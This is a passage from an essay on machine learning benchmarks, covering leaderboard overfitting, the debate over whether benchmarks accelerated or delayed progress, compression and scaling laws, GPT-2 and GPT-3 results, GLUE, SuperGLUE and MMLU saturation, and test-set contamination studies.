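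In principle this can go badly wrong. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and somebody who knows nothing submits 1,000 sets of random answers. Each set scores close to 50%. The guesser reverses every set that scored below 50%, then answers each question by a majority vote of the 1,000 sets. With k submissions and n questions, the vote's expected score is roughly

Φ(√(2k / πn))

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. Here that is Φ(0.25), or about 60%. With 10,000 submissions it would be about 79%. On any other test, the guesser would still score 50%.

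Recht and colleagues' results suggest that nothing like this happened to ImageNet. The effect has also been small on Kaggle, a competition platform that bases its final rankings on a second, secret test set. In classification contests there, it is typically under one percentage point.

Hardt has spent much of his career on this puzzle. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a Quanta Magazine interview about *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. One explanation he offers is that researchers publish a result only if it clearly beats the best so far, so most evaluations never influence anyone else's work.

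Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, turned this habit into a rule for running a leaderboard. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. They proved that such a leaderboard measures the best entry accurately, even when contestants adapt to the announced scores. With a margin of one percentage point, the guesser above would probably learn the scores of only two or three of the 1,000 sets, and so wouldn't know which of the others to reverse.

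This account is convincing when only a contest's organiser can compute scores, but less so when anyone can download the test set, because a laboratory then sees all of its own results, including those it never publishes. Barocas and colleagues present it as one of many possible explanations, and Hardt himself thinks researchers got away with the practice "mostly by sheer luck".

He has a firmer answer to why the rankings survived when the scores did not. A score depends on how hard the test images happen to be, but harder images tend to lower every model's score. Wrong labels have a similar effect. Suppose that 10% of the answers in the key to a yes-or-no test are wrong, at random. A model whose true accuracy is a will then score

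0.9 × a + 0.1 × (1 − a)

so a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%, and one with 80% scores 74%. Both scores are wrong, but the better model still wins. Hardt's group proved that for ranking purposes, organisers with unreliable labellers do best to collect just one label per image and spend the savings on more images. The calculation does assume that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the models' own mistakes.

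In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking. The Stanford AIMS Lab similarly distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, which only has to point the right way, and as a certificate, which has to get the level right.

Even rankings are less dependable when models have similar scores. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites findings by Dehghani and colleagues that the winner often depends more on which test set is used than on the method, and by Bouthillier and colleagues that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gain. These findings are compatible with Hardt's results, which compare designs that were years apart. A leaderboard could identify the important advances and still be wrong about some new records. Hardt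 also thinks that rankings became less stable with language models, partly because each model trains on different text, which may include material similar to the test.

### The case for acceleration

The statistician David Donoho (2024) gives the most specific account of how shared tests speed up research. He calls the mechanism frictionless reproducibility, which combines shared data, shared code and a competitive challenge. Someone with an idea for improving an image classifier can download the leading program, change one part, run it on the same images as everybody else and see whether the change helped. If it did, others can build on it straight away. Without shared code and data, researchers would first have to reconstruct the program from a written description, and even then couldn't tell whether a different result came from the method or the data.

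Shared tests have also drawn attention to ideas that people had overlooked. Matrix factorisation, a technique that predicts film ratings from a few hidden traits of viewers and films, had existed since at least 1998, but researchers only realised how well it worked during the Netflix Prize, a contest held from 2006 to 2009 that attracted more than 44,000 submissions. Researchers had overlooked the hidden Markov model for even longer before the 1987 speech contest.

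The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson thinks neural networks were a similar case. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, he says they carried a stigma, and that the field might have taken many more years to accept them without benchmarks such as ImageNet. His guess is plausible because AlexNet's large win on a well-known test was hard to dismiss.

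Koch and Peterson also credit benchmarks with much of the field's rapid progress. They contrast the decades after 1987 with the earlier period, when researchers chose their own questions and often couldn't agree on what would count as an answer. The comparison is suggestive, but early researchers also had very slow computers and hardly any digital data, so a shared test in 1965 might have achieved little.

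### The case for delay

The same paper also makes the main argument on the other side. It calls modern AI research a monoculture, a term from farming, where planting a single crop can raise yields but reduce variety. Its evidence comes from interviews with 45 people and from publication rates estimated using about 90,000 papers published at leading venues between 1993 and 2018. After 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied while the number on rival methods stayed roughly flat, so the rivals' share of a fast-growing field shrank.

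Koch and Peterson give data efficiency as an example of what a single scoring rule can leave out. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. The curve showed when a method learned well from little data, even if another method eventually overtook it. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these curves, so researchers have less to gain from developing methods that need little data.

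But the rule had been in force for 25 years before the monoculture appeared. During the 1990s and 2000s, decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each popular at times, and all were reasonably accurate. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety partly to limited computing power and partly to reviewers who still cared about theory. Benchmarks alone therefore can't explain the narrowing, which also required a method that kept improving with scale and companies that could afford to scale it. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a symbiosis in which large networks won on accuracy but were too opaque for researchers to judge in most other ways.

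Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that this kind of narrowing delays discoveries. They borrow the idea of exaptation from biology, in which a trait that evolved for one function later serves another. For instance, bones from the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the ear. Ideas can be reused in this way only if somebody keeps working on them while they look uncompetitive, and researchers who must beat the best existing score have little reason to do that. Ben Recht, commenting on Donoho, similarly compared machine learning to a genetic algorithm that pursues only goals on which it can improve step by step.

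One of the main examples Lotfi and colleagues give is the neglect of neural networks around 2000. They say that support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, looked stronger on the benchmarks of the time, and researchers moved to them. The scores on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, don't clearly support this. In February 1999, the best neural network on LeCun's MNIST leaderboard misread 0.7% of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 0.8% for the best support vector machine, a difference of ten digits. Methods related to support vector machines took the lead for a while in the early 2000s, but the scores alone gave researchers no strong reason to give up on neural networks.

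Researchers also had other reasons to neglect neural networks. Koch and Peterson report that support vector machines had attractive mathematical guarantees, whereas neural networks needed a lot of fiddling and repeated attempts, and trained slowly on ordinary processors. A preference for theory, which benchmarks were supposed to keep in check, probably contributed to the neglect. When two researchers complained in 2017 that deep learning had become "alchemy", LeCun replied that sticking to methods because they have a theory is like looking for lost keys only under the street light.

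The benchmarks were part of the problem, because they were too small. A test with 60,000 tiny training images could hardly show how much a far larger network would gain from more data. But bigger labelled datasets were very expensive until online marketplaces made the labour cheap, and bigger networks were impractical without faster hardware.

A lack of hardware seems to explain most of the wait. Andrew Ng and his students showed in 2007 that graphics cards could greatly speed up the training of neural networks, and AlexNet won five years later. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, revisited LeCun's 1989 network and found that it looked much like a modern one, only smaller, which supports the view that the basic design was ready long before the computers were. Still, the effects of hardware and attention are hard to separate, because graphics cards already existed for games and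 somebody had to think of using them to train neural networks. If more people had been working on neural networks in 2000, a result like AlexNet's might have come a few years sooner.

Machine translation, Lotfi and colleagues' other main example, is weaker evidence that benchmarks caused delay. Forcada and Ñeco published an early neural approach in 1997, but statistical systems, which build translations from patterns counted in existing ones, led the field until neural systems became competitive around 2014. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks did not prevent the change and eventually confirmed it. They also say that neural translation became competitive only after computing power, data and training methods had matured.

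Lotfi and colleagues complain that a new approach has to match, almost at the first attempt, a rival that has had years of tuning. This is a real disadvantage, but showing that it delayed the field would require evidence that a neural translator could have worked well on the computers of, say, 2005 if more people had tried. They don't provide any, and they concede that nobody can observe the discoveries a field failed to make. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species because they can't know which will turn out to be essential. This is a sensible argument for funding some work that scores badly, but it doesn't show how much to fund.

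Their argument is stronger where researchers don't agree on what to measure. Graders agree on whether a photograph shows a bird, and decades of experience have shown that better scores on such questions usually go with real progress. Lotfi and colleagues point out that there is no comparable agreement, or experience, for whether a system is safe, interpretable or aligned with human values. If the field organises itself early around one measure of safety, researchers may improve their scores on it for years before anyone finds out that it was the wrong measure.

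## Predicting the next word as the only objective, 2006 to 2022

ImageNet's creators had to pay tens of thousands of people to check its labels. A model that learns to predict text needs no labels, because the next word of any document serves as the right answer, so developers could train on far more material. Models trained only to predict text could answer questions, translate a little and do simple arithmetic, which is the best evidence that a single training target can produce general abilities.

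### The Hutter Prize and universal intelligence

In 2006 the AI theorist Marcus Hutter launched the Hutter Prize, which offered money to anyone who could compress a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia further than the record holder, without losing any characters. In 2020 he moved to a one-gigabyte extract and raised the fund to €500,000. Beating the record by 1% earns 1% of the fund. The contest's official page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, describes intelligent compressors as "a path to AGI", or artificial general intelligence. It explains that file size serves as the proxy because file sizes are "hard numbers", while intelligence is a slippery concept.

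The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* shows why compression might require understanding. It removes 12 words from a passage about web documents. A program that only matches strings of letters could guess that "HTML" and "XML" belong before "documents", because both appear earlier in the passage. To guess "two" before "types", it helps to count the types that follow. Only someone who knows markup languages is likely to supply "attribute values". A compressor can leave out whatever it can guess, so more understanding means a smaller file. Matt Mahoney, who helps run the contest, went further in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* and argued that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test.

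Hutter had a theory of intelligence behind this. With Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, he defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula, from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

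Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. It earned a high reward at chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. Their measure is also a single number, but an agent can score high on it only by doing well in many environments.

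Nobody can calculate the number exactly, because K is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011) accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the measure into a practical test is "not straightforward". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights, which rest on Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference. Changing the weights could change how the same agents rank.

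The prize also tests only part of what an agent needs in Hutter's account. Good compression gives good predictions, but the agent also needs decision theory to choose actions by their predicted consequences, and a compression contest doesn't test that.

### Cross-entropy and compression

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To store the word that actually comes next, a compressor needs

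log₂(1/p)

bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. A word with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, because three binary digits are enough to pick out one of eight equally likely options. If three successive words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, they would cost 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 bits, or 2 bits per word. A technique called arithmetic coding compresses a whole text to almost exactly its total.

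Cross-entropy loss, the quantity that developers minimise when they train a language model, is this average cost per word. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text, provided that nobody counts the size of the model itself. (Developers usually take natural logarithms, which gives the loss in nats instead of bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

Lowering the loss can require reasoning, but the incentive to learn it can be weak. Suppose a document contains the earlier train problem (14:40 plus 95 minutes) and its answer, 16:15. A model that can predict only that a time comes next might give 16:15 a probability of 1/64, for a loss of 6 bits. A model that can add might give it a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. Addition lowers the loss on this word by 5 bits, but if such a word comes up once in 10,000, the average loss falls by only 0.0005 bits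 per word.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that they could predict the loss from the scale of training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers of many sizes and found that the loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the amount of computation C, as long as the other two were plentiful:

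L ∝ N^(−0.076), L ∝ D^(−0.095), L ∝ C^(−0.050)

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The exponents are small, so large increases in scale bring small improvements. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take roughly a million (2²⁰) times as much. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. On books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training data, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell as the loss on the training data fell.

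Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, refined the formula after training more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because people's writing is not fully predictable. The second is the additional loss from having too small a model, and the third is the additional loss from having too little data.

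Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most new computing power to make models larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and tested this against DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Their formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 nats for Gopher, of which 0.25 comes from limited data. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same amount of computing power for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The extra data reduces the data term to 0.16, while the smaller size adds only 0.03, so the predicted loss falls to about 1.94. Despite this small improvement in predicted loss, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

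Scaling laws gave developers a reason to concentrate on next-word prediction by letting them estimate what a larger training run would achieve before paying for it. But a smooth loss curve is not itself a sign of general ability. Hoffmann and colleagues found almost the same best balance between model size and data when they trained on computer code alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, cautions that a scaling law describes the measured range and is not a universal theorem.

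### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 did without training for it

OpenAI's GPT-2 was the first clear demonstration that a model could learn other tasks by predicting text. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues suspected that existing systems generalised badly because of "single task training on single domain datasets". One remedy was to train a model on many labelled datasets at once. The two most ambitious attempts had used 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and objective, and Radford and colleagues thought hundreds or thousands might be needed.

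"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" (2019) proposed training on ordinary web text instead of labelled examples, because web text already demonstrates many tasks. An English article may quote a French sentence and then translate it, so a model that learns to predict the article gets some practice at translation. In principle, a perfect text predictor would also perform the task perfectly wherever the text demonstrates it. In preliminary experiments, models learned tasks much more slowly this way than from labelled examples, but nobody had to write the web text specially for training.

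GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on WebText, a set of about 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It was tested without further training.

| Task | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA, overlap with correct answers) | 55 | 89 for people |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63% | 59% for the best earlier system |
| French to English (BLEU, overlap with human translations) | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system without paired translations |
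| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 4.1% | 30–50% for systems that search documents |

On CoQA, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four systems that were trained on more than 127,000 example questions. But it often relied on crude shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage. Its news summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Its translation score was low but still surprising, because OpenAI had tried to remove every page that wasn't in English from the training data. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly 500 times less than translation researchers normally used.

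GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2, but with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it partly by placing a few examples of a task (typically 10 to 100) before the question, without changing the model's parameters. Its CoQA score was 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several. On TriviaQA, examples raised its accuracy from 64.3% to 71.2%, higher than that of systems trained specifically for the task that also had to answer from memory. GPT-3 could also add three-digit numbers and use a made-up word in a sentence after reading its definition. It did poorly at judging whether one statement follows from another and on some reading comprehension tests.

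Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the examples or recognised one it had seen in training. This affects how much the results show about skill transfer, because a model that learns from the examples can go beyond its training text, rather than being limited to tasks people happened to write down.

GPT-2 also did well on Hutter's original file, although OpenAI had removed Wikipedia pages from its training text. It needed 0.93 bits per character, while the prize record, after 11 years of competition, was about 1.22. But GPT-2 could not have won the prize, because the rules add the size of the decompression program to that of the compressed file to stop contestants from hiding the text in their software. At two bytes each, GPT-2's parameters take up about 3 gigabytes, or 30 times the size of the original file. A network that starts untrained and learns as it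 compresses avoids this penalty, but large ones are too slow for the time limit.

Hutter also excluded graphics cards, because he wanted to reward new ideas over spending and thought the cards put some ideas at a disadvantage. Although he had chosen a fruitful proxy, his rules excluded the approach that most improved results on it. The essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* concludes that in 20 years the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI.

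### How closely compression tracks other abilities

If Hutter was right, models that compress text better should also do better on other tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), using 31 models from many developers and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, code and mathematics papers that were unlikely to be in its training data. The correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. Scores typically differed from the line by about three percentage points.

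Prediction loss on fresh text remained informative even though every one of these models had been trained to reduce it. This is impressive because, under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. The benchmark scores were less trustworthy. Three Qwen models scored above the line in mathematics, and Huang and colleagues excluded them when fitting that line because they found signs that the models had seen benchmark questions during training.

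The correlation depends on which text the models compress, however. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared knowledge scores with how well models compressed code, or mathematics scores with how well they compressed web pages. The study also excluded poorly trained models and those trained further after text prediction. The correlation doesn't prove that better compression causes better reasoning, since more computing power and data can improve both.

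Later work on code supports a link between compression and coding ability, but not a straight-line relationship. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding test with newer models and found no clear correlation. Formatting was part of the problem. On one benchmark, StarCoder2-3B gave 136 answers from which the researchers could extract no code, but after brief training on the expected format, the number fell to one. With this correction and a wider range of coding tasks, they found a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the score. On such a curve, each equal improvement in compression multiplies the score by the same factor, so the gain in points grows as models improve. They think the earlier straight line was a short stretch of this curve. The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears,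 because they chose the logarithm after comparing how well different curves fitted.

### A narrow score with broad content

Chess and text prediction each have a single score, but only text prediction produced general abilities, because its content is more varied. Every chess position calls for the same kind of decision, and programmers found one method, fast search, that was enough to win. A model needs different knowledge to predict a recipe, a legal judgment and a computer program, and it has to fit all of that knowledge into the same parameters. A single shortcut may help it predict some pages but does little for the rest.

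This explanation fits the evidence about what the models learned. GPT-2 read very little French and was poor at it, and Huang and colleagues found that skill at compressing one kind of text predicted ability in other areas less well. The explanation also fits the CoinRun result, where variety in training helped agents with new levels. A direct test would compare two language models of equal size, one trained on varied text and the other on an equal amount of text about a single subject. Radford and colleagues trained all four of their models on WebText, so they didn't run this test.

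One can reasonably call next-word prediction a narrow proxy, depending on which kind of narrowness matters. Developers had a single number to improve, they didn't design separate objectives for translation or arithmetic, and a lower loss on text is very different from what people mean by reasoning. On this view, the GPT models are a major success for concentrating on one target. This approach clearly covered more tasks per hour of human labelling than building a labelled dataset for every task.

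Text prediction can also be seen as a mixture of many tasks that share a scoring rule. The mixture has weights, like those in the formula for training on several domains. Hoffmann and colleagues drew 45% of Chinchilla's text from one collection of web pages and 10% from another, 30% from books, 10% from news, 4% from code and 1% from Wikipedia. So developers make some choices about the mixture, even if they collect all the text they can. A model trained only on chess commentary would have the same objective but would probably know little about law.

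The second answer is more useful for deciding where to put resources. The record of text prediction supports training with one objective on varied material, but gives little support to training on one subject, such as mathematics or code, in the hope that skill in other subjects will follow.

### Equal loss, unequal abilities

Because the loss is an average, two models can have the same loss even if one is slightly better at common phrases and the other is much better at arithmetic. The closest real example in Huang and colleagues' data is the DeepSeek-Coder series, which consistently scored higher on coding tests than expected from its compression. They suspected that its developers had included private data resembling the tests in its training, but couldn't verify this.

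Early base models were weakest on tasks that required several dependent steps. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that GPT-3 could add small numbers but did poorly with large ones. Success at arithmetic depended heavily on how often the numbers appeared in text, which suggests that models were partly recalling answers. Rewording a word problem or adding an irrelevant detail could change the result. Models solved fewer than 10% of competition mathematics problems, even after fine-tuning on such problems.

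Models already had some of the ability they seemed to lack, and changing the prompt could elicit it without changing their parameters. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples before a question include the intermediate steps. Models prompted this way solved more mathematical and common-sense problems, and even the instruction "Let's think step by step" helped.

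The limits of early base models were not permanent. The small Qwen3 base model that Yin and colleagues started from could already solve most of MATH500, although this result should be treated with caution because earlier Qwen models showed signs of having been trained on test questions.

Models trained only to predict text did poorly at planning, which Hutter's theory had left to decision theory. Their training scored each predicted word against what somebody wrote, without checking whether a finished plan or solution worked. Developers responded by adding training, first with example answers and human ratings, and later with reinforcement learning that rewards correct results.

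## Tests of language ability become targets, from 2018

Prediction loss doesn't directly measure whether a model can follow an argument or answer a question, so researchers built separate tests of these abilities. Three of them, GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, came out within about two and a half years because systems kept reaching human scores on the existing test.

### GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU

In 2018 most language systems did one task, such as judging whether a film review was favourable. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to reward systems that could do several. It combined nine tasks, each a set of questions about English sentences, and averaged the results into a single score. In one task the system judged whether a sentence was grammatical, in another whether two sentences meant the same thing, and in several whether one statement followed from another. Wang and colleagues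 deliberately included some tasks with very few training examples (one had 634), expecting systems to do well on these only by reusing what they had learned elsewhere.

At first the test worked as intended. The strongest early system without pretraining on whole sentences scored 63.7. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 and Google's BERT scored 80.2. Both did better because they had learned from large amounts of unlabelled text before developers trained them on the individual tasks. By July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4, compared with 87.1 for people without special training.

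GLUE also included hand-written examples that test specific points of logic and grammar and don't count towards the score. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, people scored 0.80 on these examples and the systems scored 0.42. Large gaps in understanding remained even though the average GLUE score had passed the human level.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) tried again with *SuperGLUE*, which they hoped would be a "simple, hard-to-game measure". They selected eight of about 30 proposed tasks, choosing ones that most college-educated English speakers could solve but BERT could not. They weighted the tasks equally because they had no fair way to decide which mattered more. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed the average human score in December 2020, about 19 months after the test appeared, by 89.9 to 89.8.

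The result depended heavily on averaging scores across tasks. DeBERTa scored below people on five of the eight tasks, and trailed them by about four points at working out whom a pronoun refers to. It made up the difference mainly with a lead of about nine points on one reading task, where several answers can be correct and people did unusually badly. Microsoft nevertheless called the overall result "an important milestone toward general AI".

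Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) thought such tests missed most of the specialised knowledge in models' training text. Their paper, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced MMLU, a test with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. GLUE and SuperGLUE supplied training data for each task, but MMLU gives a model at most five examples before it answers.

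Versions of GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters scored about 25%, roughly what guessing would give. The full model scored 43.9% overall, with subject scores ranging from 26% on college chemistry to 69% on US foreign policy. Crowd workers scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. The researchers expected the test to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

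In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla had already passed the 63.4% on MMLU that forecasters expected for June 2023. By 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, leading models scored above 87% even on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. The co-chairs of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* described the leading models as "nearly indistinguishable from one another".

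### Whether a finite test can stand for general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no such test could have done what people wanted from it. Their title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything. He walks through a carrot room and a hall of very light things, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. A finite dataset can't contain everything either, even if more categories are added.

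They object in particular to how designers choose the tasks. A test of general language understanding would derive its tasks from a theory of what understanding involves, but GLUE and SuperGLUE mostly drew on existing datasets that other researchers found interesting. Both tests cover only English, and GLUE barely tests how people use context to work out what a speaker means. Both also mix knowledge of a language, which applies to any subject, with knowledge of the world, which has no obvious limit. A high score shows only that a system can handle the included tasks.

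This is a sound objection to calling a score a measure of general ability, but a much weaker objection to using the test. Raji and colleagues say explicitly that they don't deny that benchmarks are useful. A test can rank systems correctly without covering everything, much as ImageNet's rankings stayed informative when its scores did not. GLUE gave researchers early, clear evidence that pretraining on unlabelled text worked, and the method later succeeded far beyond GLUE's nine tasks.

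A ranking is useful only if the top systems scored well because they are better at the skill being tested. This is hard to check for models trained on much of the public internet.

### Contamination and the rewritten mathematics test

Hendrycks and colleagues took MMLU's questions from free online sources, so a model trained on web text may have seen some of them. Outsiders usually can't check whether it has. *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2025) reports that most developers don't publish figures on how much test material their training data contains, and that nobody else has access to that data.

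Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, avoided this problem by testing models on new questions. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a popular set of word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of the same kind, without help from any language model. In one of them, somebody buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make a $24 profit, and the model has to find the selling price per share ($44). As in the earlier retest of ImageNet models, a model that had merely fitted the old questions should do worse on the new ones.

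The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues matched them on the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers. They showed people four old problems and one new one, and asked them to identify the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two models that couldn't have memorised GSM8K (GPT-2, which is older, and GPT-NeoX-20B) did about equally well on both sets.

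Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, as did several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

Even the worst-affected models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell 6%, but it still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a model with 25 times its parameters. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the training data for that model alone. They think it is more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

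They also checked whether memorisation explained the drops. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen, so they measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K questions. Its rank correlation with the size of the drop was only 0.36. (They also label this figure r², which would imply a correlation of 0.6.) One model with a large drop assigned the questions a rather low probability, while the Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but hardly any drop. Some of the drops may therefore come from developers collecting similar problems for training, or keeping whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

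*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports a controlled experiment in which researchers trained small models, of up to 344 million parameters, on web text plus varying numbers of copies of the MATH test set. Models trained on more copies scored higher, through memorisation rather than better reasoning. Even with one copy, models reached a lower loss than the researchers' scaling law predicted for clean text at any scale. Training on more fresh text weakened the effect, which may be why the few leaked problems helped Llemma so little.

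### Training on the test task

A developer can also raise a score without using any test questions, by training the model on the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and don't consider it cheating. In late 2023, developers began to report such practices, including adding instructions and answers to the pretraining text, rewriting documents as questions and answers, and choosing the mixture of training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

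Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They compared models from before and after November 2023 at equal computing power by fitting the formula

accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, and c is the point at which models begin to do better than chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older ones with the same C. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

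They then trained every model on the same material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little, so the newer models' lead almost disappeared.

| Test | Newer models' lead at equal compute (points) | Lead after the same practice (points) |
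|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Grade-school science, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Common sense, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The last two rows come from a further experiment that separates knowledge from familiarity with a format. The science and common-sense tests normally measure which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead on this version. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. The lead on MMLU itself shrank to under one point once they removed the list. Newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but they didn't know noticeably more than older models trained with the same computing power.

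This also changes how to interpret the early MMLU results. GPT-3's smaller versions had scored no better than chance, which made the ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. After practice on 64,000 examples, older models began to beat chance with less than a tenth of the computing power previously needed. Some of the smaller models probably had relevant knowledge that they couldn't use because of the test's format.

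The interpretation is less certain for GSM8K. Practice on 600,000 worked problems teaches models more than a format, and much of what they learn may be the arithmetic reasoning that the test is meant to measure. Equal scores afterwards show that the older models could catch up with little extra training, but not that the newer models' original lead was unreal. Without that training, a user would have got more correct answers from the newer models.

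The study holds computing power constant, while developers were using more of it every year, so it does not show that progress had stopped either. But it does weaken the case for using benchmarks to rank models. Before the practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models clearly beat Meta's Llama 2, while the Pythia models, whose training text contained little that resembled the tests, did no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families improved with computing power in almost the same way. The original ranking would have misled anyone choosing a base model to train further.

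Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became common. Similarly, they recommend giving every model the same preparation before comparing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) applies this idea to models fine-tuned for reasoning. These beat their base models by an average of 27%, but the difference almost vanished once reinforcement learning had familiarised all the models with the test task. Models that had learned from a stronger model's answers seem to have kept some of their advantage.

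### How many tests have saturated

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems' scores can no longer be told apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text-based benchmarks. They took the difference between the best score and the fifth best, divided it by the statistical uncertainty of that difference to get R, and calculated

saturation = exp(−R²)

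The result is close to 1 when the top five are practically tied and close to 0 when they are clearly separated. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with values of at least 0.7.

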